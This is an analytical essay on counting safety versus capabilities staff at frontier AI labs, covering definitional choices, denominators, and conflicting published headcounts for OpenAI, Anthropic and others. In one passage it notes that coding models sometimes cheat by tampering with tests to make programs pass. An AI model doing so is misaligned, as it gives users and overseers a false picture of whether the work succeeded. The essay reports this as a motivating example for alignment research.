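# Counting safety staff at AI labs: the ratio of safety to capabilities headcount as a campaign metric

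## What the ratio measures and why campaigners use it

The ratio of safety to capabilities headcount compares the number of employees at an AI company who work to reduce harm from AI systems with the number who work to make those systems more powerful or more useful. Journalists, campaigners and policy writers use it to judge how seriously to take a company's statements about safety. For example, in the March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) compared the safety staff of the leading AI companies with their whole workforce, and wrote that the safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to a second-hand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the tally was about 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%.

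### Shares and ratios

The companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Safety staff are employees whose main job is to reduce harm from AI systems, and capabilities staff are those whose main job is to make models more powerful or useful. Many employees, such as salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and accountants, belong to neither group.

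Those definitions depend on identifying each person's main job, which is hard for people whose research mixes safety and capabilities. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects most research at a lab to be such a mixture. The ratio also depends on how broadly "safety" is defined. A narrow count includes only researchers on alignment (making models pursue intended goals) and interpretability (explaining what happens inside them). A middle count adds the people who test models for dangerous abilities and build technical safeguards. A wide count adds policy enforcement, trust and safety, safety policy and security staff. According to Mentat, Olson did not define a safety role, so readers can't tell from the 3.4% alone which of these counts it is.

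Writers also mix up two ways of expressing the result. The safety share is safety staff as a percentage of a stated total. The safety-to-capabilities ratio is safety staff divided by capabilities staff, usually written as 1 to some number. A lab of 100 people, with 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities, has a safety share of 10% but a ratio of 1 to 9. If *s* is the safety share and everybody else works on capabilities, the ratio is 1 to (1 − *s*)/*s*. A share of 5% is therefore a ratio of 1 to 19, 25% is 1 to 3, and one third is 1 to 2.

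That conversion works only if everyone in the total works on safety or capabilities, and labs employ other staff too. Suppose 10 of the same 100 people work on safety, 50 on capabilities and 40 on everything else. The safety share of all staff is still 10%, but the ratio is 1 to 5, and the safety share of the 60 research staff is about 17%. If the lab then hires 40 salespeople, the safety share of all staff drops to about 7% while the ratio stays at 1 to 5, though nothing about the lab's research has changed. A critic who wants a low figure will therefore divide by all staff, while a lab that wants a high one will divide by research staff. Both can be honest if they state which total they used. Olson's 3.4% is a share of the whole workforce, so converting it to "1 to 28" would be a mistake, because that counts every lawyer and account manager as capabilities staff.

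Either figure describes how a lab divides its people, which is an input to safety rather than a measure of it. It leaves out how good the people are, how much computing power they get and whether anyone listens to them. In autumn 2026, for example, OpenAI fired three safety employees. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, defended their conduct in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and wrote that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside safety organisations. A headcount would show the loss of three staff but not this fear, which is the bigger loss if they are right about it.

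A headcount also misses work done by AI models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models reached a 97% performance improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. A lab could in principle double its safety research this way without hiring anybody. It could do the same with capabilities research, so it isn't obvious which way automation biases the ratio. The ratio still captures how many people are available to direct and check each kind of work, which may turn out to be the more useful way to read it.

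### Why a number, and why staff

Every frontier lab can point to a safety team and a list of safety papers, so a general complaint that labs neglect safety is easy to dismiss. A number is harder to dismiss because campaigners can compare a lab's safety share with another lab's, or with its own two years earlier, and ask for an explanation of the difference. A number also fits in a headline. Olson's image of the aeroplane depends on a figure that readers can picture as a cabin full of passengers.

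Comparing the ratio across labs requires them all to define safety staff the same way, and tracking it over time requires the definition to stay the same. Even then, a change over time can be ambiguous. If a lab grows from 100 people with 10 on safety to 200 people with 15 on safety, its safety team has grown by half, but its safety share has fallen from 10% to 7.5%. The lab can accurately cite the first change, and its critics can accurately cite the second. Which matters more depends on whether a lab needs more safety work as it grows, and people disagree about that.

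Money and computing power would arguably be better measures of a lab's priorities than staff, but outsiders count staff because they can see them. People have names, job titles, online profiles and publications. Employees of several labs signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026, and some gave enough detail to be classified from the letter alone. Anca Dragan signed as Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment, and Micah Carroll gave "Misalignment Preparedness, OpenAI" as an affiliation. But Leo Gao signed as a "Member of Technical Staff" at OpenAI, a title that fits nearly any kind of research, and Jan Leike, one of the best-known alignment researchers, gave only the name of the employer, Anthropic. To classify people like these, a counter has to check their publications, which is tedious but requires only an internet connection.

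Outsiders cannot do the same for compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips) or for budgets. When CBS News asked the major labs how much of their compute goes to safety research, none gave a number. The obstacle is mostly access, since compute itself is quite measurable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a lab should divide its chips, cites research showing that compute is detectable and quantifiable, and that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capabilities research is harder, as Gan acknowledges. From one frontier lab's published 2026 accounts, Gan calculates that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers, but that figure combines safety and capabilities. The 5% safety share in Gan's baseline scenario is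 assumed.

So the staff figure is popular largely because it is convenient. Campaigners can still use it, but they should be ready to explain why visible staff numbers are a fair proxy for the resources that outsiders can't see.

### What campaigns have demanded

The best-known numerical demand in this area is about money. In October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Its authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, and the journal *Science* later published a version. The paper also made several demands without numbers: registration of frontier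 systems, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting, legal liability for foreseeable harms, and powers for governments to license or halt development. Insurance Journal opened its report with the one-third demand, which is roughly the prominence campaigners hope a number will get.

The call is loosely worded. Bengio and colleagues described the third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If all the remaining money goes to capabilities, a third for safety means a ratio of 1 to 2, which is comparable only in a generous sense. The two would be equal only if another third went to something that is neither. The money is also meant for a broad range of work. Alongside interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities, their research agenda includes work to reduce bias and to reflect the values of the many populations that AI will affect, much of which a narrow count of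 safety staff would leave out. A third of a research budget also need not mean a third of the researchers. Chips take up a large part of a frontier lab's research spending, so a lab could meet the demand by giving a small safety team an enormous amount of compute.

A group of Chinese and Western scientists made a second call in the same month. They asked leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to "AI safety", without the first call's mention of ethical use. They also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. The text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

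Later demands have mostly been about compute, as was OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% to alignment research. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the one-third paper, wanted companies to devote 20 to 30% of their compute to studying how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). In a later interview with CBS News, he said "like a third". In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government set a legal minimum, starting at perhaps 5% of a lab's compute and rising to roughly 25%. Labs would have to use this compute for safety research whose results they publish, or donate it to outside non-profits, and auditors with extensive access to the companies would check compliance.

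The largest collective statement by lab employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, contains no ratio of safety to capabilities staff. Its organisers counted 1,171 signatories on the letter's own page, and the Institute for Progress later put the total at more than 1,300. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 were from OpenAI. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any lab to hire more safety researchers or to move existing staff. This fits their view that each company is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, since a staffing rule at one lab would do little about that pressure. The Institute for Progress found the request general enough to cover many possible policies and offered its own version, in which labs that cross a danger threshold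 would have incentives to shift "compute and talent" away from the riskiest research. Shifting talent means moving staff, so this comes close to a staffing proposal, but the think tank attached no figure to it.

Other employee campaigns have sought different things. In June 2024 a group of AI company employees asked for a culture of open criticism, an anonymous way to raise concerns, and protection from retaliation (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The three people OpenAI fired in 2026 ended their letter by recommending that the company embed outside safety auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers talk to the rest of the field. According to Curi, employees have won some changes. Staff say they helped push OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers on regulation, and the company's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that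 some researchers had openly criticised.

Shareholders have not taken up staffing either, as far as the 2026 season shows. SHARE (2026), a Canadian investor group, and two other investors filed a proposal asking Alphabet, Google's parent company, to add AI oversight to the charter of its board's audit committee. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* lists the topics on one big technology company's ballot that year, which included visa policy, child safety and climate goals but not safety staff. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders to file proposals.

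No known campaign, shareholder resolution or employee petition has demanded a set staff ratio, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. So far, campaigners have used the ratio more to accuse labs than to make demands of them. One possible reason is that insiders don't think headcount is the bottleneck. In their letters, they repeatedly raise openness, outside scrutiny and the pace of development. This explanation is tentative, because a letter that a thousand people from different teams will sign also has to avoid the question of whose team should grow.

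The difference between an accusation and a demand matters because a demand gives labs a stronger reason to game the ratio, meaning to improve the reported number without improving what it is meant to show. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people make it a target. A lab has limited reason to manage its safety share while only outside columnists calculate it. Once a regulator or a large customer insists on 20%, a lab with 10 safety staff in 100 can get there by replacing ten departing non-safety staff with safety researchers, or by giving ten engineers new job titles. Changing titles is much cheaper, and the two look the same from outside.

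## Deciding who counts as safety staff and what to divide by

Anyone counting safety staff needs written rules for who qualifies and what total to divide by, in order to notice when a lab has only changed job titles. It is best to write the rules before counting, because these two choices can change a lab's safety share more than tenfold even if nobody joins or leaves.

### The top of the fraction

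The narrow count covers alignment and interpretability researchers, who might train models to admit when they are unsure or trace which parts of a network produce a given answer. Few people dispute that this is safety research, and it is fairly visible. One OpenAI alignment researcher wrote in an online discussion that the company publishes most of its work relevant to existential risk, and that what it keeps internal is usually about more practical harms. But the narrow count would exclude people who work to stop a lab's models from helping someone make a pathogen, even if the lab employed a hundred of them.

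The middle count adds people who test whether a model can assist with weapons or break into computer systems, and engineers who build the filters and monitors that catch such uses. These are technical jobs aimed at severe harms, and a lab needs them before it can release a powerful model responsibly. But the line between this work and capabilities work is less clear, because a product team would also want the results of tests that measure how well a model hacks.

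The wide count adds the investigators who ban abusive accounts, the trust and safety staff who handle problems such as self-harm and harassment, safety policy staff, and security staff. Its advantage is that it is closer to what most people mean by "safety". A former OpenAI engineer recalled seeing more safety work on practical risks, including hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, than on theoretical ones such as AI systems seeking power. The alignment researcher thought OpenAI's use of the word was closer to the layperson's than the AI safety community's was. So a campaigner who uses the narrow count to tell the public that a lab has 60 "safety staff" will probably mislead some people.

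Much of the wide count grows with the number of customers, so a higher count is weak evidence that a lab trains its next model carefully. A chatbot with a billion users needs more people to handle abuse than one with a million, as a social network would.

Some people would define safety staff even more broadly. In 2022 an OpenAI employee listed the teams whose work seemed useful for reducing existential risk, and included the reinforcement learning and human data teams, which most people doing a count would put under capabilities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a study of research papers from labs and universities, covers "safety and reliability" together and classes training from human feedback as alignment. That may suit a survey of papers, but a staff count using the same rule would include a good part of a lab's model training staff.

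The middle count is probably the best default for a single headline figure. It includes the staff who do technical work against severe harms, and it doesn't rise merely because a lab has more users to police. Anyone who has the data should publish the other two counts beside it.

### The bottom of the fraction

A company's total number of employees is the easiest figure to divide by, because companies disclose it and journalists report it. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported its revenue per employee as $6.6 million, which can be calculated from revenue and total staff alone. There is no comparable public figure for the number of people who work on its frontier models.

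The weakness of dividing by this total is that sales hiring, which has been fast, lowers the ratio. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the roles that labs were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Postings are not staff, as they point out, and one listing can produce ten hires or none. Still, if hiring roughly follows the postings, safety staff will tend to become a smaller share of all employees at both labs.

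Dividing by total headcount also makes labs harder to compare. Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini, so Google DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI companies, counts only the staff of the main AI division for companies like Google, and warns that this is not exactly comparable with OpenAI's total. Many OpenAI employees do support jobs whose counterparts at Google may not be counted in the AI division. If the two labs had identical research teams, DeepMind would therefore show a higher safety share.

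Dividing by technical staff excludes salespeople and lawyers, but it still includes the many engineers whom labs now hire to help customers install and use their products. Their job is closer to sales, and Denain and Hutcheson put such roles at 11% of Anthropic's openings and 17% of OpenAI's. OpenAI was also advertising 21 roles connected with designing its own chips, 15 for a consumer device and seven in robotics. A counter would have to decide whether to include each group.

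The total that fits the question best is the number of people who work on frontier models, meaning those who design, train, test and safeguard a lab's most capable general-purpose systems. Finke (2026) sorted labs' publications by topic in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, and one commenter replied that the fraction of frontier language-model work that goes to safety is what matters. DeepMind also has large science programmes and can publish that work freely, while all the labs keep most of their language-model capabilities research private. Any wider total makes a lab that also studies proteins or the weather look worse than one that only builds chatbots, even though that research doesn't affect whether its chatbot is safe.

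Only the lab knows its total frontier headcount, and it decides who is included. Engineers who keep the computing clusters running support frontier training along with everything else, and a lab could raise its safety share by leaving them out. An outsider will usually have to divide by all employees and acknowledge that this lowers the safety share. Someone who can make a lab answer questions should ask for the frontier total and a list of the teams in it.

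### One lab, several percentages

A hypothetical lab has 4,000 employees, of whom 600 work on frontier models. It has 60 safety staff on the narrow count, 140 on the middle count and 400 on the wide count. Everyone in the middle count works on frontier models, but the wide count adds 260 people in enforcement, policy and security who do not.

| Safety staff | Share of all 4,000 employees | Share of the 600 on frontier models |
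|---|---|---|
| Narrow count: 60 | 1.5% | 10% |
| Middle count: 140 | 3.5% | 23% |
| Wide count: 400 | 10% | No valid figure |

The 10% is arguably the most misleading of these figures, because two different counts produce it. It can mean 60 researchers out of 600 or 400 staff in various roles out of 4,000, so two labs that both report 10% may staff safety very differently.

The cell is empty because everyone counted in the numerator of a share must also be counted in the denominator. Dividing 400 by 600 would give 67%, but 260 of those 400 people don't work on frontier models, so they aren't among the 600. Adding them to the denominator would give 400 out of 860, or 47%, but the total would then need another name because it would include people who don't work on frontier models.

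A narrower definition of safety staff should leave the number of capabilities staff unchanged. Suppose that 140 of the 600 people are in the middle count and the other 460 all work on capabilities. The ratio of safety to capabilities staff is then 140 to 460, or about 1 to 3.3. A counter who prefers the narrow count of 60 might subtract it from 600 and report 1 to 9, but that treats 80 people who test for dangerous abilities and build safeguards as capabilities staff. The correct narrow ratio is 60 to 460, or about 1 to 7.7.

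### Jobs that fit more than one category

Training from human feedback is the hardest job to classify as safety or capabilities. People compare a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to give more answers of the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse to help with a bomb, but it also teaches the model to be clear, polite and useful, which is what customers pay for. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists teaching models to follow user instructions as one of the ways the company trains them for safety, though the same description fits ordinary product work.

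A workable rule is to leave the general feedback team out of all three counts, except for members whose main job is preventing a specific harm, such as by getting the model to refuse requests about weapons. If the invented lab has 50 of its 600 people on general feedback training, counting them would raise its middle share from 23% to 32%. The drawback of leaving them out is that a lab that builds safety into its main training team, arguably where it belongs, scores worse than one with a separate safety team that nobody consults.

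Among monitoring staff, engineers who build systems to detect dangerous behaviour by a model or its users belong in the middle count, and those who review the alerts and close accounts belong in the wide one. Security staff go in the wide count only. OpenAI lists both monitoring and information security among its layers of defence, and there is a good argument for including security, since a thief who copies a model can strip out its safeguards. But security staff also protect trade secrets and payroll records. Counting only the people who guard the models would be more accurate, but outsiders could hardly ever apply that rule, so the wide count includes some ordinary corporate security.

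Managers count as safety staff if most of the people under them do. An executive in charge of both safety and capabilities counts toward the total but not as safety staff. This rule is easy to apply, but it ignores authority, and an executive who can delay a release may matter more to safety than thirty researchers who can't.

Contractors are best left out of both halves of the ratio and reported separately. Epoch AI likewise looks for full-time, permanent staff and not part-time data contractors, though it notes that its sources may not all measure this the same way. Including contractors can distort the ratio. If the invented lab hired 1,000 outside moderators and put them in both halves, its wide share would rise from 10% to 28%. The drawback of excluding contractors is that labs outsource different things. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 open roles at xAI for people who produce or label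 training data, while the other labs tend to outsource that work or hire for it less visibly. The same work would therefore count toward xAI's total but not toward that of a lab that outsources it.

Several labs also host fellows, who do research there for a limited period, as in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fellows too should have a separate line, because a lab could otherwise raise its safety share for a few months by timing a programme around the count. This gives too little credit to labs whose fellows do serious research, as some fellows do.

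The accurate way to count people who split their time is in full-time equivalents (FTE). If 40 of the invented lab's capabilities researchers each spend a quarter of their time on safety, that adds 10 FTE, and the middle share becomes 150 out of 600, or 25%, provided the 600 is also in FTE. Only the lab has the records for this, and even there the quarter may be a guess. Outsiders have to count each person once, by main job, so someone who spends 60% of the week on safety counts as a whole safety employee and someone who spends 40% isn't counted as one at all. In a large lab with many part-time contributors, this could miss a lot of safety work. One compiler of public estimates, who counted only full-time safety teams at the labs, acknowledged this weakness.

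### Whether safety and capabilities can be separated

So many awkward cases suggest a more basic objection, that safety and capabilities are not separate kinds of work. OpenAI comes close to this view when it writes that it does not yet fully understand the relationship between capabilities, safety and alignment, and that it wants to learn "how to optimize safety and capability under a unified objective". If it succeeded, it would make little sense to ask how many of its researchers work on safety, because they all would.

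A coding model told to make a program pass its tests will sometimes cheat, for instance by tampering with the tests. Work to prevent this is plainly alignment research, because the model is pursuing something other than what its user intended. It also makes the model a better product, and a lab that found a reliable fix would have a commercial reason to keep it secret.

According to the OpenAI alignment researcher, the company explicitly encourages safety research that is also useful for capabilities. The researcher says colleagues see the overlap as a merit and are generally confused by the suggestion that it might be better for safety work not to advance capabilities. The researcher also expected fewer promotions and less respect for doing the alignment work that seemed most important in the long run. This is one employee's account, and other teams may differ. But if it is right, a lab's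 safety staff could gradually move towards work that helps the next product, and the shift would not be visible in headcounts because the safety share could hold steady for years.

Work that helps the business can still count as safety work. Responding to the charge that safety teams mostly serve public relations, an interpretability researcher pointed out that labs have an obvious commercial interest in their models not causing bioterrorism. Preventing that is safety work whatever the motive. Some critics worry that safety research can end up speeding up capabilities. They say that published interpretability work gives other researchers ideas for stronger models. A defender of the field replied that the big advances have come from elsewhere. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from thinking about how to do more calculations in parallel. Counting staff can't settle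 this disagreement, which is a good reason to classify jobs by their purpose rather than their eventual effects. An interpretability researcher would then count as safety staff even if a finding later helps a competitor train a better model.

The usual reply to the objection is that a fixed rule, applied every year, still shows a trend even if it draws the line in a debatable place. This is mostly right, and we can check how large an error would change the trend. Suppose the invented lab grows from 600 to 900 people on frontier models while its middle count goes from 140 to 150. Its safety share falls from 23% to 17%. The lab protests that the rule leaves out 30 researchers in mixed roles who do safety work. Including them, it started at 170 out of 600, or 28%. To stay at 28%, it would now need 255 safety staff, so the group left out would have to have grown from 30 to 105. That could have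 happened, but the lab would need to show it, and it has the records to do so.

The reply is weaker when the lab reorganises. If it moves 60 of its 140 safety staff into product teams to do the same work as before, a rule based on team names will show a fall from 23% to 13%. A fixed rule also doesn't help much in judging whether a lab's share is high enough, or in comparing labs that organise themselves differently. The claim that a lab's share has halved in two years is easier to defend than the claim that 10% is too low, or that one lab's 12% is better than another's 9%.

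A counter can also address the objection by reporting a range instead of classifying every job as either safety or capabilities. Suppose 140 of the 600 clearly work on safety, 360 clearly work on capabilities, and 100 do work that reasonable people would classify differently. The safety share is then between 23% and 40%, which is a wide range and makes a poor headline. But if next year's range is 12% to 20%, the share has fallen however one classifies the disputed jobs.

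### What a published figure should state

Anyone who publishes a safety share should at least give the safety count, the total it was divided by, the date, and how part-time work was counted. Olson's column left the safety count undefined. It also compared investment in safety roles with the money that goes into making systems more powerful, and a share of staff can't measure spending.

The date of a headcount is easy to forget, but it can distort the ratio as much as the definition of safety staff. In 2023, The Information reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 employees since the start of the year, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. Twenty safety staff would have been 5.3% of OpenAI in February and 2.6% by the time of the report. Combining a safety count from one month with a total from another could have made the result wrong by a factor of two.

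This kind of mismatch is common in figures about AI companies, because new staff totals appear irregularly. Epoch AI notes that the latest staff counts for OpenAI and Anthropic are older than the latest revenue figures. The revenue per employee that Fried cites is twelve months of revenue divided by the most recently reported annual headcount, which may be some months old. Market-research firms also often give higher headcounts than press reports do for the same company.

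All of this fits in two sentences, which for the invented lab might read: "On 1 March, 140 (23%) of the 600 employees who work on frontier models were safety staff on the middle count, which covers alignment, interpretability, dangerous-capability testing and technical safeguards. We counted each person once, by main job, and left out contractors and fellows."

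## The published and leaked counts

The safety headcounts in circulation come from a newspaper columnist, an independent researcher, a former OpenAI employee and an annual industry survey. None comes from a lab. The counts for OpenAI alone range from 15 people to about 200, mostly because the sources counted different kinds of work as safety.

### Olson's 373

In the newest count, published on 18 March 2026, Olson estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. Olson calls the count "a rough estimate". The column is behind a paywall, and Mentat, the second-hand source for the totals, lists the counting method as undisclosed, so anyone who wants to repeat the count next year has no method to follow.

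Mentat also puts safety staff at roughly 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. It doesn't say who reported these figures, so they may not be Olson's. If they are, Anthropic and DeepMind have about 170 safety staff between them, so each has fewer than OpenAI.

OpenAI's percentage of safety staff would also be fairly high. It had about 4,500 employees at the time, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the column, so 200 people would be 4.4% of its staff. The other three labs together would have about 173 safety staff among 6,500 employees, or 2.7%. OpenAI may employ proportionally more safety staff than the other three combined, but it is at least as likely that its figure of 200 covers more kinds of work than theirs. Outsiders can't tell which is true without a definition of who was counted.

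The same blog post reports that OpenAI planned to grow to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, with the new hires going to product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI would then need about 355 safety staff to keep their share at 4.4%. If it still had 200, the share would fall to 2.5%.

### McAleese's dataset

Stephen McAleese, an independent researcher, published the only count that lists labs separately and explains its method. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worldwide worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its technical list gives Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. The non-technical list gives OpenAI and DeepMind 10 each.

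xAI appears on neither list, and Anthropic and Meta are missing from the non-technical one. These gaps probably don't mean zero. When a reader asked why the non-technical list included DeepMind but not other labs with governance teams, McAleese promised to add more of them.

McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he called an intuitive guess. For the labs, he relied on published research agendas and output, and counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. His count is close to the narrow count but excludes people who split their time.

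Several readers thought the lab figures were too low. One was surprised by the low counts for Anthropic and DeepMind, and another believed that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he might be underestimating both labs because they had grown so quickly.

The dataset contains a reason to agree with them. It counts 31 technical staff at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, one more than at DeepMind. It counts 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute, ten more than at Anthropic. An outsider can count nearly all the staff of a safety organisation from its team page, but can count a lab's safety staff only on the teams they can identify. Comparisons between labs and non-profits are therefore biased against the labs. Comparisons between two labs are more reliable, but they still favour the one that publishes more.

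Another reader used McAleese's own revisions to estimate the undercount. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were under 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but the new dataset's figure for that year is over 100. The reader argued that if each revision adds people who had been working on safety all along, the current total is probably missing people too, and the true figure might be 50 to 100% higher. For technical safety, that would mean 900 to 1,200 people instead of 600.

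This inference is probably too strong, because part of the revision comes from a change in method rather than from counting people who had been missed. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. The new model gives each organisation its 2025 size in every year since it was founded, which raises all the early figures. It gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, for example, the year it started. McAleese also added organisations that the first version had missed, so there is some undercount, but the revisions don't show how large it is.

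The same assumption makes the dataset useless for tracking a single lab. It has only one number for Anthropic, so it can't show whether Anthropic's safety team grew or shrank between 2023 and 2025. The worldwide trend is also uncertain. McAleese estimated 300 technical FTEs in 2022, so a rise to 600 in three years would be growth of 26% a year, which is too high to the extent that the 2022 list missed organisations. The curve he fitted to the new data rises by 21% a year, which is probably too low because the model inflates the early years.

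### An older count that doesn't fit

The *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), an annual industry survey, estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs. The previous year's edition had identified fewer than 100.

Some of the tripling in one year may come from how the researchers were counted, although the labs were growing and a real tripling is possible. The 2021 edition "identified" its researchers and the 2022 edition "estimated" them, and an estimate can include people whom nobody has found by name. The 2022 edition also had a contributor who helped particularly with AI safety, so its search may have been more thorough.

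The survey's 300 is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's figures. In 2022, he estimated that there were 300 technical safety researchers in the entire world, including those at universities and non-profits. In 2025, he found only 90 at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together. If both sources had counted the same kind of person at the same labs, the number of safety researchers there would have fallen by 70% during a hiring boom, which is hard to believe. More likely, the survey included more companies or a broader range of work, such as research on making models reliable. Quoting its 300 from 2022 next to McAleese's 90 from 2025 would therefore falsely suggest a steep decline.

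### Why OpenAI has been given both 16 and about 200

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. That August he told *Fortune* that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. He said only about 16 were left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him describing the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout.

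OpenAI's reply neither confirmed nor disputed the count, and it contained no number. A spokesperson said that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. The reply shows that, without an agreed definition of safety staff, a company can answer a claim about one group of researchers with a statement about its products.

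Kokotajlo's figure for the fall is better supported than either of his totals. He had left four months earlier, so he presumably learned of the later departures from the news or from friends who still worked there. But Goldman names ten people who had resigned, including the two leaders of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had since dissolved. Those ten account for most of the drop of about 14, and readers can check the names. Nobody has published the names of the 16 who stayed. Some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and it isn't clear whether Kokotajlo counted all of them.

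Company growth can't explain much of the difference between the earlier counts and the figure of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI in March 2026. McAleese's figure for OpenAI in September 2025 was 15, almost the same as Kokotajlo's a year earlier. Even if McAleese had missed two thirds of the people he was looking for, the right number would be 45. OpenAI would then have had to hire more than 150 alignment researchers in six months to reach 200, and people would have noticed hiring on that scale.

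Most of the difference must therefore come from the definition of safety staff. Kokotajlo was counting people concerned with controlling future, much more powerful systems. Goldman notes that other people at OpenAI focused on the safety of its current models. Including people who test models, build safeguards or enforce usage rules could easily bring the total to 200. So the 16 is roughly a narrow count, though it may include a few governance researchers, and the 200 is probably a middle or wide one.

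Both numbers can be right, but combining them gives nonsense. A defender of OpenAI could claim that its safety staff grew from 16 to 200 in under two years. A critic could divide the 16 by OpenAI's 4,500 employees in 2026 and report a safety share of 0.4%, though the two counts are 19 months apart.

Figures for single teams cause a similar problem. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven employees when the company disbanded it in February 2026. The blog post contrasts those seven people with a whole company racing to build AGI, as if nobody else there worked on safety. A count of OpenAI's safety staff should include that team as only one of many entries.

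### The staff totals are uncertain too

Total staff numbers can be just as inconsistent as safety counts. In late March 2026, Intelligibberish put Anthropic's headcount at about 1,500. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* put it at roughly 5,000 by June. Both figures can be right only if the company more than tripled in about ten weeks.

The accounts Anthropic published in October, before its share sale, fit the higher figure better. At the $6.6 million of revenue per employee that Fried reported, 5,000 employees would bring in $33 billion a year. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Dividing that half-year's revenue alone by $6.6 million gives about 2,500 employees. The 1,500 figure was probably an old number that writers kept repeating.

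This could affect Olson's 3.4%. Suppose the total of 11,000 included 1,500 people at Anthropic when the company had 4,000. The correct total would be 13,500, and the safety share would fall to 2.8%. But a safety count from the same old source would also be too low, and correcting it would push the share back up. Neither correction is possible without knowing the date and origin of each number.

Even an exact headcount would leave out most of a lab's costs. Franzen reports that Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel and $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Both totals include safety and all other work.

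### Comparing the world's safety researchers with the labs' employees

A 2026 note written for the French administration estimates that there were 1,250 safety researchers worldwide in 2025, and compares that number with a combined workforce of over 17,000 at the frontier companies. Campaigners may be tempted to copy this comparison, which works out to 7.4%, or about one safety researcher for every 14 lab employees.

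The 7.4% compares 1,250 people working on safety worldwide with 17,000 lab employees. Most of the 1,250 work at universities, non-profits and government bodies, so the figure doesn't measure the share of lab staff who work on safety. McAleese's dataset, which supplied 1,100 of the 1,250, has only 90 technical and 20 non-technical safety staff at the labs, or 0.6% of the 17,000. The true share is probably higher than 0.6%, because McAleese seems to have missed many lab staff, but nobody can work out from the 1,250 and the 17,000 how far the 7.4% is from it.

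Calling all 1,250 "safety researchers" is also generous. About 500 of them come from McAleese's non-technical list, which includes campaign groups such as Pause AI and 50 people at the European AI Office. Some of the list's entries are too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs listed for the centre did work specifically relevant to governing very powerful AI.

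The note adds the remaining 150, made up of 100 researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and 50 on Safeguarded AI, a British research programme. But McAleese had already counted 75 people at the institute, so unless the 100 are all additional staff, the note counts some people twice.

The 17,000 figure has the opposite problem because it counts every kind of employee, including salespeople and recruiters, rather than only capabilities researchers. It includes 3,000 people at Meta's AI lab. The authors call the figure a proxy for the gap in research effort and expect that adding companies they left out would bring it closer to 20,000.

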